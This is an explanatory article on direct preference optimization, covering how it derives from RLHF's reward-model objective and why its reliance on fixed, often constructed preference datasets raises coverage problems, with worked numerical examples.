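# Direct preference optimization without a reward model: why it depends on constructed preference data, and how that data is built

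## How does RLHF turn human preferences into a trained model?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains language models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. DPO has the same mathematical objective as RLHF but fewer components, so it is easiest to understand by starting with RLHF.

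### Policies and preference pairs

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). It generates a response by sampling a token, appending it to the text and repeating. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so a response of ten tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of 1 in 1,024. These products quickly become tiny, so practitioners work with their logarithms instead (about −6.9 in this example).

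In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In RLHF, the language model is the policy and a complete response is an action. π(y | x) usually denotes the probability that policy π gives to response y after prompt x.

A model pretrained on web text continues documents and often fails to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers address this by collecting prompts with good responses and training the model to make each token of those responses more probable.

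SFT trains a model to imitate good responses, so somebody has to write them, and nothing in the data shows what a bad response looks like. Comparisons help with both problems. Each one identifies a worse response as well as a better one, and, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an expert one.

Suppose a labeler compares two responses to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a runny yolk?" Response A is "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." Response B is "Great question! Eggs are a wonderful source of protein. Boil yours for twelve minutes and the yolk will be perfectly runny." The labeler picks A, because twelve minutes makes a hard yolk. The prompt, the chosen response A and the rejected response B form one preference pair. The pair records that the labeler preferred A, but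 not why or by how much.

### The three stages

The standard recipe dates from 2022, when OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three stages, each with its own data.

1. Fine-tune. A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts.
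2. Train a reward model. For another 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses sampled from OpenAI's own models. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. From these pairs the team trained a separate network that takes a prompt with a response and returns one number, the reward.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning. This stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The policy wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the policy toward responses with higher scores.

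The reward model starts as a fine-tuned language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score. The reward model doesn't have to be the same size as the policy. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computing power and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

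The later stages improved the model's outputs. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the model trained with SFT alone about 73% of the time. They also preferred outputs from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

By 2026, according to Lambert, RLHF had become one part of a longer training process that also included reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right, for example in mathematics. Leading models go through many rounds of training. Developers still rely on preference training for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness.

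### From choices to scores

Labelers produce choices, and reinforcement learning needs scores. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a labeler preferring response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

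where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The right-hand side contains only the difference between the two rewards. If response A about the egg has a reward of 3 and response B has a reward of 2, the gap is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Rewards of 103 and 102 give the same 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 2 means about 7.4 to 1.

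Training the reward model means finding scores that make the labelers' actual choices probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the reward model already scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 and training on the pair changes the model's parameters little. The loss rises to 2.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points below the rejected one, and the parameters change much more.

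The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so a reward has no meaning on its own. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the loss, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair share the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by hand, and chose it so that the labelers' demonstrations scored 0 on average. The derivation of DPO depends on this freedom to shift the rewards for each prompt.

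Bradley-Terry is also a strong simplification because it gives each response one score for everybody and treats disagreement between people as noise around that score. In the InstructGPT data, two labelers agreed only about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on the choices of some labelers predicted those labelers' choices with 72% accuracy and other labelers' choices with about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. The reward model therefore picks up real information about preferences, but it is wrong often enough that its scores shouldn't be trusted without limit.

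### Reward on a leash

The objective of the third stage takes that into account. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues use, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's own responses to the training prompts. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the policy taken after SFT. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Averaging log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses sampled from the policy gives an estimate of it. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that are improbable under the reference model. The constant β (beta) sets the size of the penalty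 per unit of divergence.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the egg prompt had only two possible responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0, and the reference model gave each a probability of one half.

| Policy's probability of A | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
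| 90% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

With a small beta, the policy should answer A almost every time. With a beta of 1, the best policy answers A 73% of the time, because answering A more often would raise the divergence penalty by more than the reward. The Bradley-Terry probability for a gap of 1 is also 73%. The two match because both are the logistic function of the reward gap, and DPO builds on this link.

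Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves variety, where pure reward maximization could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The first reason matters more here. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and a policy that optimizes hard against it will eventually produce text unlike anything in them. High scores on such text may reflect the reward model's errors.

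### What PPO does

Ordinary gradient training cannot optimize the objective directly because a response consists of discrete tokens, and sampling them is not differentiable. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by learning through trial and error.

In simplified form, a round of PPO begins with the policy generating responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each response, and the algorithm subtracts the penalty, which for a single response is β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. If a response scores 2.0, its log-ratio is 5 and β is 0.1, the net reward is 1.5. A separate network, the value function, estimates the expected reward at each point in the response. The advantage is the outcome minus this estimate. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one.

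PPO is called "proximal" because it is designed to keep the policy close to where it started each round. It takes several gradient steps on the same batch, so it compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy generated the batch. Once the ratio of the two moves beyond a set range in the direction the advantage favors, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. For example, with a range of 20% either way, if a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 at sampling, raising it above 0.12 adds nothing to the objective. After these steps, the policy generates a new batch and the next round begins.

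This process takes a lot of compute because PPO uses four networks (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function), often all of them large, and generates new text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to avoid this computation.

### RLHF also starts from a fixed set of pairs

Standard RLHF, like DPO, starts with a stored preference dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) describes a procedure in which developers first train the reward model on this fixed dataset, then use it to label the policy's new responses. No human judges the responses generated during PPO. The reward model's knowledge of people's preferences comes from the pairs collected in the second stage, plus whatever general knowledge it inherited from pretraining.

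Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can alternate the second and third stages by having labelers compare responses from the newest policy and training a new reward model on the results. In practice, most of their comparisons came from the supervised models, and only some came from policies trained with PPO. Both RLHF and DPO depend on a dataset of pairs, but RLHF uses it to train a reward model that can score new text during training, while DPO trains the policy on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

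### Two distinctions that often get mixed up

Researchers use two pairs of terms to describe how RLHF and DPO differ. Training is offline if it uses a dataset fixed in advance, and online if new responses are generated and labeled during training. Responses are on-policy if they come from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from another model, a person or a much earlier version of the model.

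Many papers move both at once. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), for instance, contrasts online learning on samples from the current policy with offline learning on fixed samples from the reference model. That is a fair description of the two most common setups, but the distinctions can come apart, as Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, stress. All four combinations are possible:

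| | On-policy responses | Off-policy responses |
|---|---|---|
| Online | PPO: the policy writes, the reward model scores at once | Another model writes new responses during training and a judge labels them |
| Offline | The starting model writes all the pairs, labelers mark them once, and training follows | A public dataset of answers by other models or by people |

Gao and colleagues found that online training on off-policy responses is rare. They also point out that the algorithm alone does not determine which row a project belongs in. DPO can run online if there is something to compare new responses during training.

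Researchers differ on how to label the bottom-left cell. Gao and colleagues apply the strict definition from reinforcement learning, under which samples from the starting model count as off-policy once the first update has changed the policy. Lambert reports a looser usage in work on preference training, where "on-policy" also covers responses from the checkpoint at which preference training begins. In DPO as Rafailov and colleagues first outlined it, the reference model writes both responses for every prompt, people label them, and the dataset stays fixed. After the first update, this data is off-policy under the strict definition but still on-policy under the looser one. The pairs are a true sample of what the policy would write at the first update, and become slightly less representative with each later one.

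## How does DPO train on preferences without a reward model?

The last stage of RLHF searches by trial and error for the policy that best balances reward against divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this search by using an exact formula for the best policy under any given reward. Solving this formula for the reward expresses it in terms of the policy, the reference model and a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in any comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so substituting this expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss on the policy itself.

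### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt x. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses, so the whole RLHF objective is one average:

E[r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization. Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), both terms fit inside one logarithm, and the task is to minimize

E[log (π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)))].

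The denominator is the response's reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If these products added up to 1 over all responses, the expression would be the KL divergence between the policy and the products, and it would reach its minimum of zero when the two matched. In general they don't add up to 1, so the next step is to divide them by their total,

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over all responses y.

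This total, the partition function, depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model but not on the policy. Dividing by it changes the objective only by a constant, so the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In the egg example, A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and their reference probabilities are equal. With a beta of 1, the formula's products are 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36 for A and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for B. These add up to 1.86, so the best policy for that beta gives A a probability of 1.36 / 1.86, or 73%. With a beta of 0.1, A's factor rises from 2.72 to about 22,000, and its probability exceeds 99.99%.

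Rafailov and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work. The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible responses of just ten tokens.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

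In the egg example with a beta of 1, the first term is 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B. The second term is 0.62 for both, so adding the two terms gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Substituting the formula into that model therefore cancels Z(x):

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log (π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log (π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))).

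Nobody has π*, but this equation predicts what labelers would choose if π* were a particular policy. DPO puts the trainable policy π_θ in its place (θ stands for the model's parameters) and adjusts θ to make the labelers' actual choices probable. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(β log (π_θ(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β log (π_θ(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x))).

DPO uses the reward model's loss but replaces the reward model's score with β log (π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), the implicit reward of response y. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's.

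DPO computes the loss for each preference pair from four numbers, the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and under the reference model. Neither model generates any text. Since the reference model is frozen, developers can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset before training starts, which according to Lambert halves peak memory use.

### A worked example

Suppose beta is 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −18. The reference model therefore gives the rejected response about 7 times the probability of the chosen one. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. The table compares this starting point with two policies that training might reach.

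| | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Implicit reward, chosen | Implicit reward, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy P | −19 | −20 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Policy Q | −22 | −24 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.513 |

Policy P has the desired effect, making the chosen response 2.7 times as likely as before and the rejected one about a seventh as likely. Policy Q makes the chosen response about seven times less likely, but it has the lower loss because it makes the rejected response about 400 times less likely, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.

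Probabilities must add up to 1, so under Q the lost probability has moved to responses outside the pair. The loss has no term for those responses and doesn't distinguish good ones from bad. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, shows an actual DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter model in which the margin widened while the chosen responses' log-probability drifted down.

### What each training step does

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the parameters would have to move to increase it, and training moves them the opposite way. For one pair, the gradient is

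−β · σ(r̂(x, rejected) − r̂(x, chosen)) · [∇ log π_θ(chosen | x) − ∇ log π_θ(rejected | x)],

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The part in square brackets pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The σ term is a weight between 0 and 1, and equals the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, falls to 0.05 at a margin of 3, and rises to 0.95 at a margin of −3. Pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly therefore have the most influence.

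"Wrongly" here means relative to the reference model. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5, whether the reference model favors the chosen response or the rejected one.

The weight also limits how far training pushes a pair, because it is already below 0.01 at a margin of 5. Log-probabilities have no lower bound, so a method without the weight would keep lowering the log-probability of rejected responses at full strength indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried such a method, called unlikelihood training, which raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. When asked to summarize Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over.

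Beta determines how much the policy must change to produce a given margin. A margin of 1 means the policy predicts that labelers will prefer the chosen response 73% of the time. To reach that margin, the two log-ratios must differ by 10 if beta is 0.1, but only by 1 if beta is 1. A larger beta therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as it does in RLHF. However, PPO calculates its penalty on fresh responses throughout training, while DPO applies beta only to the stored pairs.

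### In what sense is the language model a reward model?

The DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to a theorem about equivalent reward functions. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. Equivalent reward functions predict the same choices and have the same best policy.

The theorem assumes that β is positive and that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Then every family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that has the form β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any member of the family produces it. In the egg example, the rewards 1 and 0 become 0.38 and −0.62. The implicit reward can therefore express every pattern of preferences that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward can. DPO does fit a reward model,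 and the language model being trained is the best policy for that reward model.

Before preference training, the policy equals the reference model, so the implicit reward of every response is 0 and can't be used to tell good responses from bad ones. After training, developers can use the implicit reward to score new responses, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that those scores will be accurate.

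*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the response, while an implicit one computes it from the probabilities of the response's tokens. The experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The implicit reward models tended to rank unseen responses less accurately, especially when the researchers had paraphrased or translated the responses. On mathematics and code, which were new to both types, the implicit models did as well or better.

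Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's sensitivity to wording. Raising the implicit reward of one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it, because the paraphrase uses different tokens. This suggests that the exact wording of the training responses matters more for DPO than for a separate reward model.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can rank responses well without being able to write good ones. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs in which the chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but the language model could not generate a single valid route. The implicit reward measures the relative change in a response's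 probability, so a correct response whose probability rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ gains a clear advantage in reward but will still almost never be generated.

### When does DPO give the same result as RLHF?

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF is exact in the derivation, but the derivation makes assumptions that real training doesn't meet.

One assumption behind DPO is that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the closest fit to the true reward that the policy can express, where closeness depends on how often each response pair appears in the data.

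Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, all equally likely at the start. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most of the pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO raises the probability of the first and so lowers that of the second, which is the best of the three. With a beta of 10, for example, the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. Every label comes from the true reward and the data is unlimited, so the mix of pairs alone causes the failure. RLHF with the correct reward would never do worse than the starting policy. A one-parameter model exaggerates the problem, and the example doesn't show how large the effect is in a real language model.

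RLHF has a corresponding weakness, since its reward model may be too limited to represent the true reward. The gap in size between OpenAI's reward model and its largest policy is the kind of mismatch that Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, have in mind. They compared the two methods assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
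|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Both methods reach the best policy | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

With limited data, the methods can differ even in the top-left case. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which only k of a response's d features affect its reward. With n preference pairs, DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n, while a reward model designed to use only a few features can achieve an error of about k log(d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, that is roughly 1,000/n against 70/n, ignoring constants. Human preferences may not have such a simple structure.

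DPO's equivalence to RLHF also requires the implicit reward to be correct for every possible response, which is why *The Importance of Online Data* calls the equivalence "folklore". Training on a dataset can at best make the implicit reward accurate, on average, for the kinds of response the dataset contains. For other kinds of response, nothing in DPO's loss keeps the policy near the reference model.

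When labelers disagree, by contrast, the methods still arrive at the same policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows this, and also shows that the policy is generally not the one with the highest average benefit.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* for a further condition, that the best RLHF policy must give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail if the reference model strongly favors the rejected response. In the worked example above, the best policy ranks the chosen response first only if its true reward is more than 0.2 higher than the rejected response's, meaning labelers would prefer it more than 55% of the time. If the preference is weaker, DPO's loss can fall while the rejected response remains more likely.

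That is a useful warning about how to read the loss, but less convincing as a difference between DPO and RLHF. The Bradley-Terry substitution works whichever response is more probable, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's best policy can also assign the rejected response a higher probability.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

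The first task was to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on reviews and had it write four continuations for each of 25,000 short openings. A sentiment classifier ranked the four, which made six pairs per opening and 150,000 in total. The first DPO paper therefore already used an artificial preference dataset, with no human comparisons. Because the classifier defined the true reward, the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method achieved at a given divergence from the reference model. Over 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly instead of a learned reward model's scores. The conditions favored DPO because the reference model had written all the responses and the labels contained no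 human disagreement.

The second task was to summarize Reddit posts, using human preferences that OpenAI researchers had collected earlier. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, which is the least random setting and the one at which PPO did best. When the team applied the same models to news articles, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%.

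When the team also compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, people preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% when it didn't, because GPT-4 tended to favor longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The team used the concise prompt for its main results.

The third task was single-turn dialogue, using 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. GPT-4 preferred the responses of a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to the dataset's own chosen responses. DPO performed about as well as generating 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, a method that takes far too much computation for everyday use. The experiment had no proper comparison with PPO. The team could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base model, so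 they used the best-of-128 method as a rough substitute.

The results showed that DPO worked on small models and could compete with the PPO implementations of the time, although Lambert reports that reinforcement learning did slightly better in later comparisons. Adoption took a few months. According to Lambert, practitioners first had to find suitable data and surprisingly low learning rates, and the first popular model trained with DPO, Zephyr-β, appeared in October 2023.

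The three experiments also differed in which model generated the responses. The reference model generated them in the sentiment task, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend. The Reddit summaries came from a different model with similar training, and the dialogue responses came from a model the team could not identify. They expected most users to work with responses from another model, as in the latter two tasks, because reusing a public dataset is easier than generating responses and collecting new labels. If the model that generated the responses is unavailable, they advise first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model. This makes the chosen responses more likely under the reference model and reduces the mismatch between it and the model that generated the data, but the pairs still contain responses from another model.

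## Why does removing the reward model make DPO depend on data prepared in advance?

In RLHF, the reward model scores the policy's own responses during training. Standard DPO has no component that does this, so nearly everything it learns about preferences has to be in the dataset before training starts. If DPO could collect such judgments as it trained, it would matter less whether another model had written the pairs in the dataset.

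### What the reward model does during training

Suppose that partway through PPO, the policy answers the egg prompt with "Seven minutes if the egg is straight from the fridge", which no labeler has seen. The reward model still scores this response. The score may be wrong, but PPO can use it immediately to make the response more or less likely.

In RLHF, the reward model can score unlabeled responses, so training can also use prompts without labels, as InstructGPT's last stage did. In Rafailov and colleagues' Reddit experiment, PPO trained on extra unlabeled posts that DPO didn't use.

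A reward model can also score new responses as the policy changes. If the policy starts opening every answer with a compliment, the reward model will score such answers in the next batch. A fixed dataset may contain no such responses. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that fixed comparisons can hide ranking errors that responses from the current policy would expose.

DPO's loss needs a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. It needs two responses because the term with Z(x) cancels only when the loss compares responses to the same prompt. Someone or something must label the better response in any new pair before DPO can train on it.

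Rafailov and colleagues left open whether the policy could label new pairs itself, using its implicit reward. Suppose the implicit reward is 1 higher for one new response than for another, which corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. If a program draws the label at random with that probability, 73% of the updates favor the first response with a weight of 0.27, and 27% favor the other with a weight of 0.73. The updates cancel on average, so the policy learns nothing. If the program always picks the response with the higher implicit reward, training strengthens the policy's existing preference, whether or not that preference is right.

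Implicit rewards are also less reliable on unfamiliar data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that they were 3% less accurate than separate reward models on average, and 7% less accurate at worst, across five settings where the test data differed from the training data. Razin and colleagues (2025) saw a similar tendency. Self-labeling can still have some value. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) improved a DPO model's summaries by generating several and keeping the one with the highest implicit reward, although a separate reward model chose significantly better.

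Without a reward model to score responses during training, developers need labels in advance for every pair DPO will learn from, on all the kinds of prompt that matter. They also have to anticipate what the policy will write later in training, which is harder because it depends on the training itself.

### In what sense does DPO "need" this data?

RLHF needs preference pairs too. Swamy and colleagues point out that when a reward model scores a new response, it extrapolates from the same pairs that DPO uses.

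Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two methods reach the same policy, however few pairs there are and however little they cover, if three conditions hold: the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, the optimization is perfect, and the policy can represent the solution. Even the benefit of unlabeled prompts may be small. When they nearly tripled the number of prompts for which a reward model labeled fresh summaries, the win rate barely improved. They tested only one task with small models, so extra prompts could matter more elsewhere.

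RLHF trains the policy on responses it writes itself, while DPO trains it only on the stored pairs, so DPO's effect on other responses depends on how the model generalizes.

DPO's loss works the same way whether a person or a program supplied the labels, so DPO doesn't need artificial data. Rafailov and colleagues used human labels for summarization and dialogue.

### What "artificial" means, and why constructed data became usual

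An artificial preference dataset consists of pairs built for training, in which models or rules produced the responses, the labels or both. By this definition, the human-labeled summaries and dialogues in the original DPO experiments were partly artificial, because models wrote the responses.

Constructed labels became common largely because human ones are expensive and slow to collect. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give this expense and delay as the reason developers typically collect a dataset once and keep it fixed. At one minute per comparison, 60,000 pairs would take 1,000 hours to label, and people would have to label again whenever the policy had changed enough to require new pairs.

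Reusing a public dataset avoids this cost, but the responses usually come from other models. A developer who wants comparisons of their own model's responses can generate the responses cheaply but then has to get them labeled. Labeling with another model or a rule is much cheaper than hiring people.

In a recent example, *OffSeeker* (2026) describes how developers trained an AI agent for research tasks with DPO to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. They had a fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, and they scored the attempts before DPO training instead of during it. They then paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst and kept only the pairs in which the chosen attempt had a strictly higher score. This gave them about 21,000 pairs.

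An ordinary reward model can also score responses in advance. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) computed rewards once for a stored set of responses, then trained the policy so that the differences between its implicit rewards matched the differences between the computed ones. They prove that this is equivalent to optimizing the RLHF objective if the stored responses are diverse enough. Whether scoring in advance can replace scoring during training therefore depends on which responses are in the dataset.

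### A bad policy with a perfect loss

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what can go wrong when the preference data doesn't cover every possible response. The reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to the three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset contains one pair, in which A is chosen over B.

If the policy gives A probability a and B probability b, the margin is β log(a/0.5) − β log(b/0.5), which simplifies to β log(a/b). The DPO loss is therefore

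log(1 + (b/a)^β).

C's probability does not appear in this formula. The loss approaches its minimum of zero as b approaches zero, as long as a stays above zero. The table shows the results for several policies with a beta of 0.1.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Moderate improvement | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.589 | 0.37 |
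| Mostly C | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.489 | Infinite |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Another minimum of DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | Infinite |

The last policy answers C nine times out of ten, although there is no evidence that C is good. It has the same DPO loss as PPO's solution. Even the "mostly C" policy has a lower loss than the moderate improvement, because its ratio of b to a is smaller.

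PPO avoids this because its penalty depends on the responses the policy generates. A policy that answered C would incur a penalty of β log(0.9/0), which is infinite, so no finite reward could offset it. DPO computes log-ratios only for A and B, so C never incurs a penalty. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that the policies PPO can reach are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss.

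Real language models give almost every response a probability above zero, so in practice the penalty gives weaker protection against errors in the reward model. Suppose the reference model gave C a probability of 0.1% and split the rest equally between A and B. With a beta of 0.1, if the reward model scored C the same as A, the best policy would give C only about 0.2% as often as A. But if the reward model mistakenly scored C 0.62 points higher than A, the best policy would give the two responses equally often.

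Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses, using preference pairs that covered only some of the responses. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO used the flawed reward model but still found the best policy because of its penalty.

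Larger datasets can have the same problem. Fisch and colleagues consider any number of pairs in which no response appears more than once, and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. Some of the policies that minimize the loss then give nearly all their probability to responses outside the data and almost none to the chosen responses. A larger beta slows the approach to such a policy, but the policy still minimizes the loss. Actual training runs usually stop long before the loss reaches its minimum, so this result doesn't predict what a typical run will produce.

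### Coverage: how much the dataset has to contain

According to *The Importance of Online Data*, the example by Xu and colleagues has two weaknesses. It assumes that labelers always prefer A to B, which requires an infinite reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model. It also allows the implicit reward to be arbitrarily wrong.

The paper gives a stronger version without these assumptions, in which rewards are finite and the implicit reward is nearly correct for A and B. Lowering the implicit rewards of A and B by 0.01 each from their values under the best policy leaves the margin between them, and therefore the DPO loss, unchanged. With a beta of 0.1, however, the probabilities of A and B each fall by about 9.5%, and the probability they lose goes to C. Since the reference model never answers C, the KL divergence becomes infinite and the RLHF objective falls to minus infinity. A tiny error on the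 responses in the dataset can therefore come with an unlimited loss in the objective that DPO is supposed to optimize.

To rule this out, the dataset needs global coverage. If the reference model wrote the responses, global coverage means that there is a finite number C_glo such that

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo

for every policy π, prompt x and response y. The implicit reward's mean squared error on the reference model's responses is ε. The paper proves that DPO's shortfall from the best possible value of the RLHF objective is then at most on the order of

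C_glo · √ε.

The error ε is an average over the reference model's responses, but the trained policy may concentrate on responses that the reference model rarely produces. C_glo limits how much this can magnify the error.

Global coverage is a demanding condition. Because "every policy" includes one that always gives the reference model's least likely response, C_glo must be at least 1 divided by the probability of that response. If the response's log-probability is −100, C_glo is at least 10⁴³, and the bound is useless in practice.

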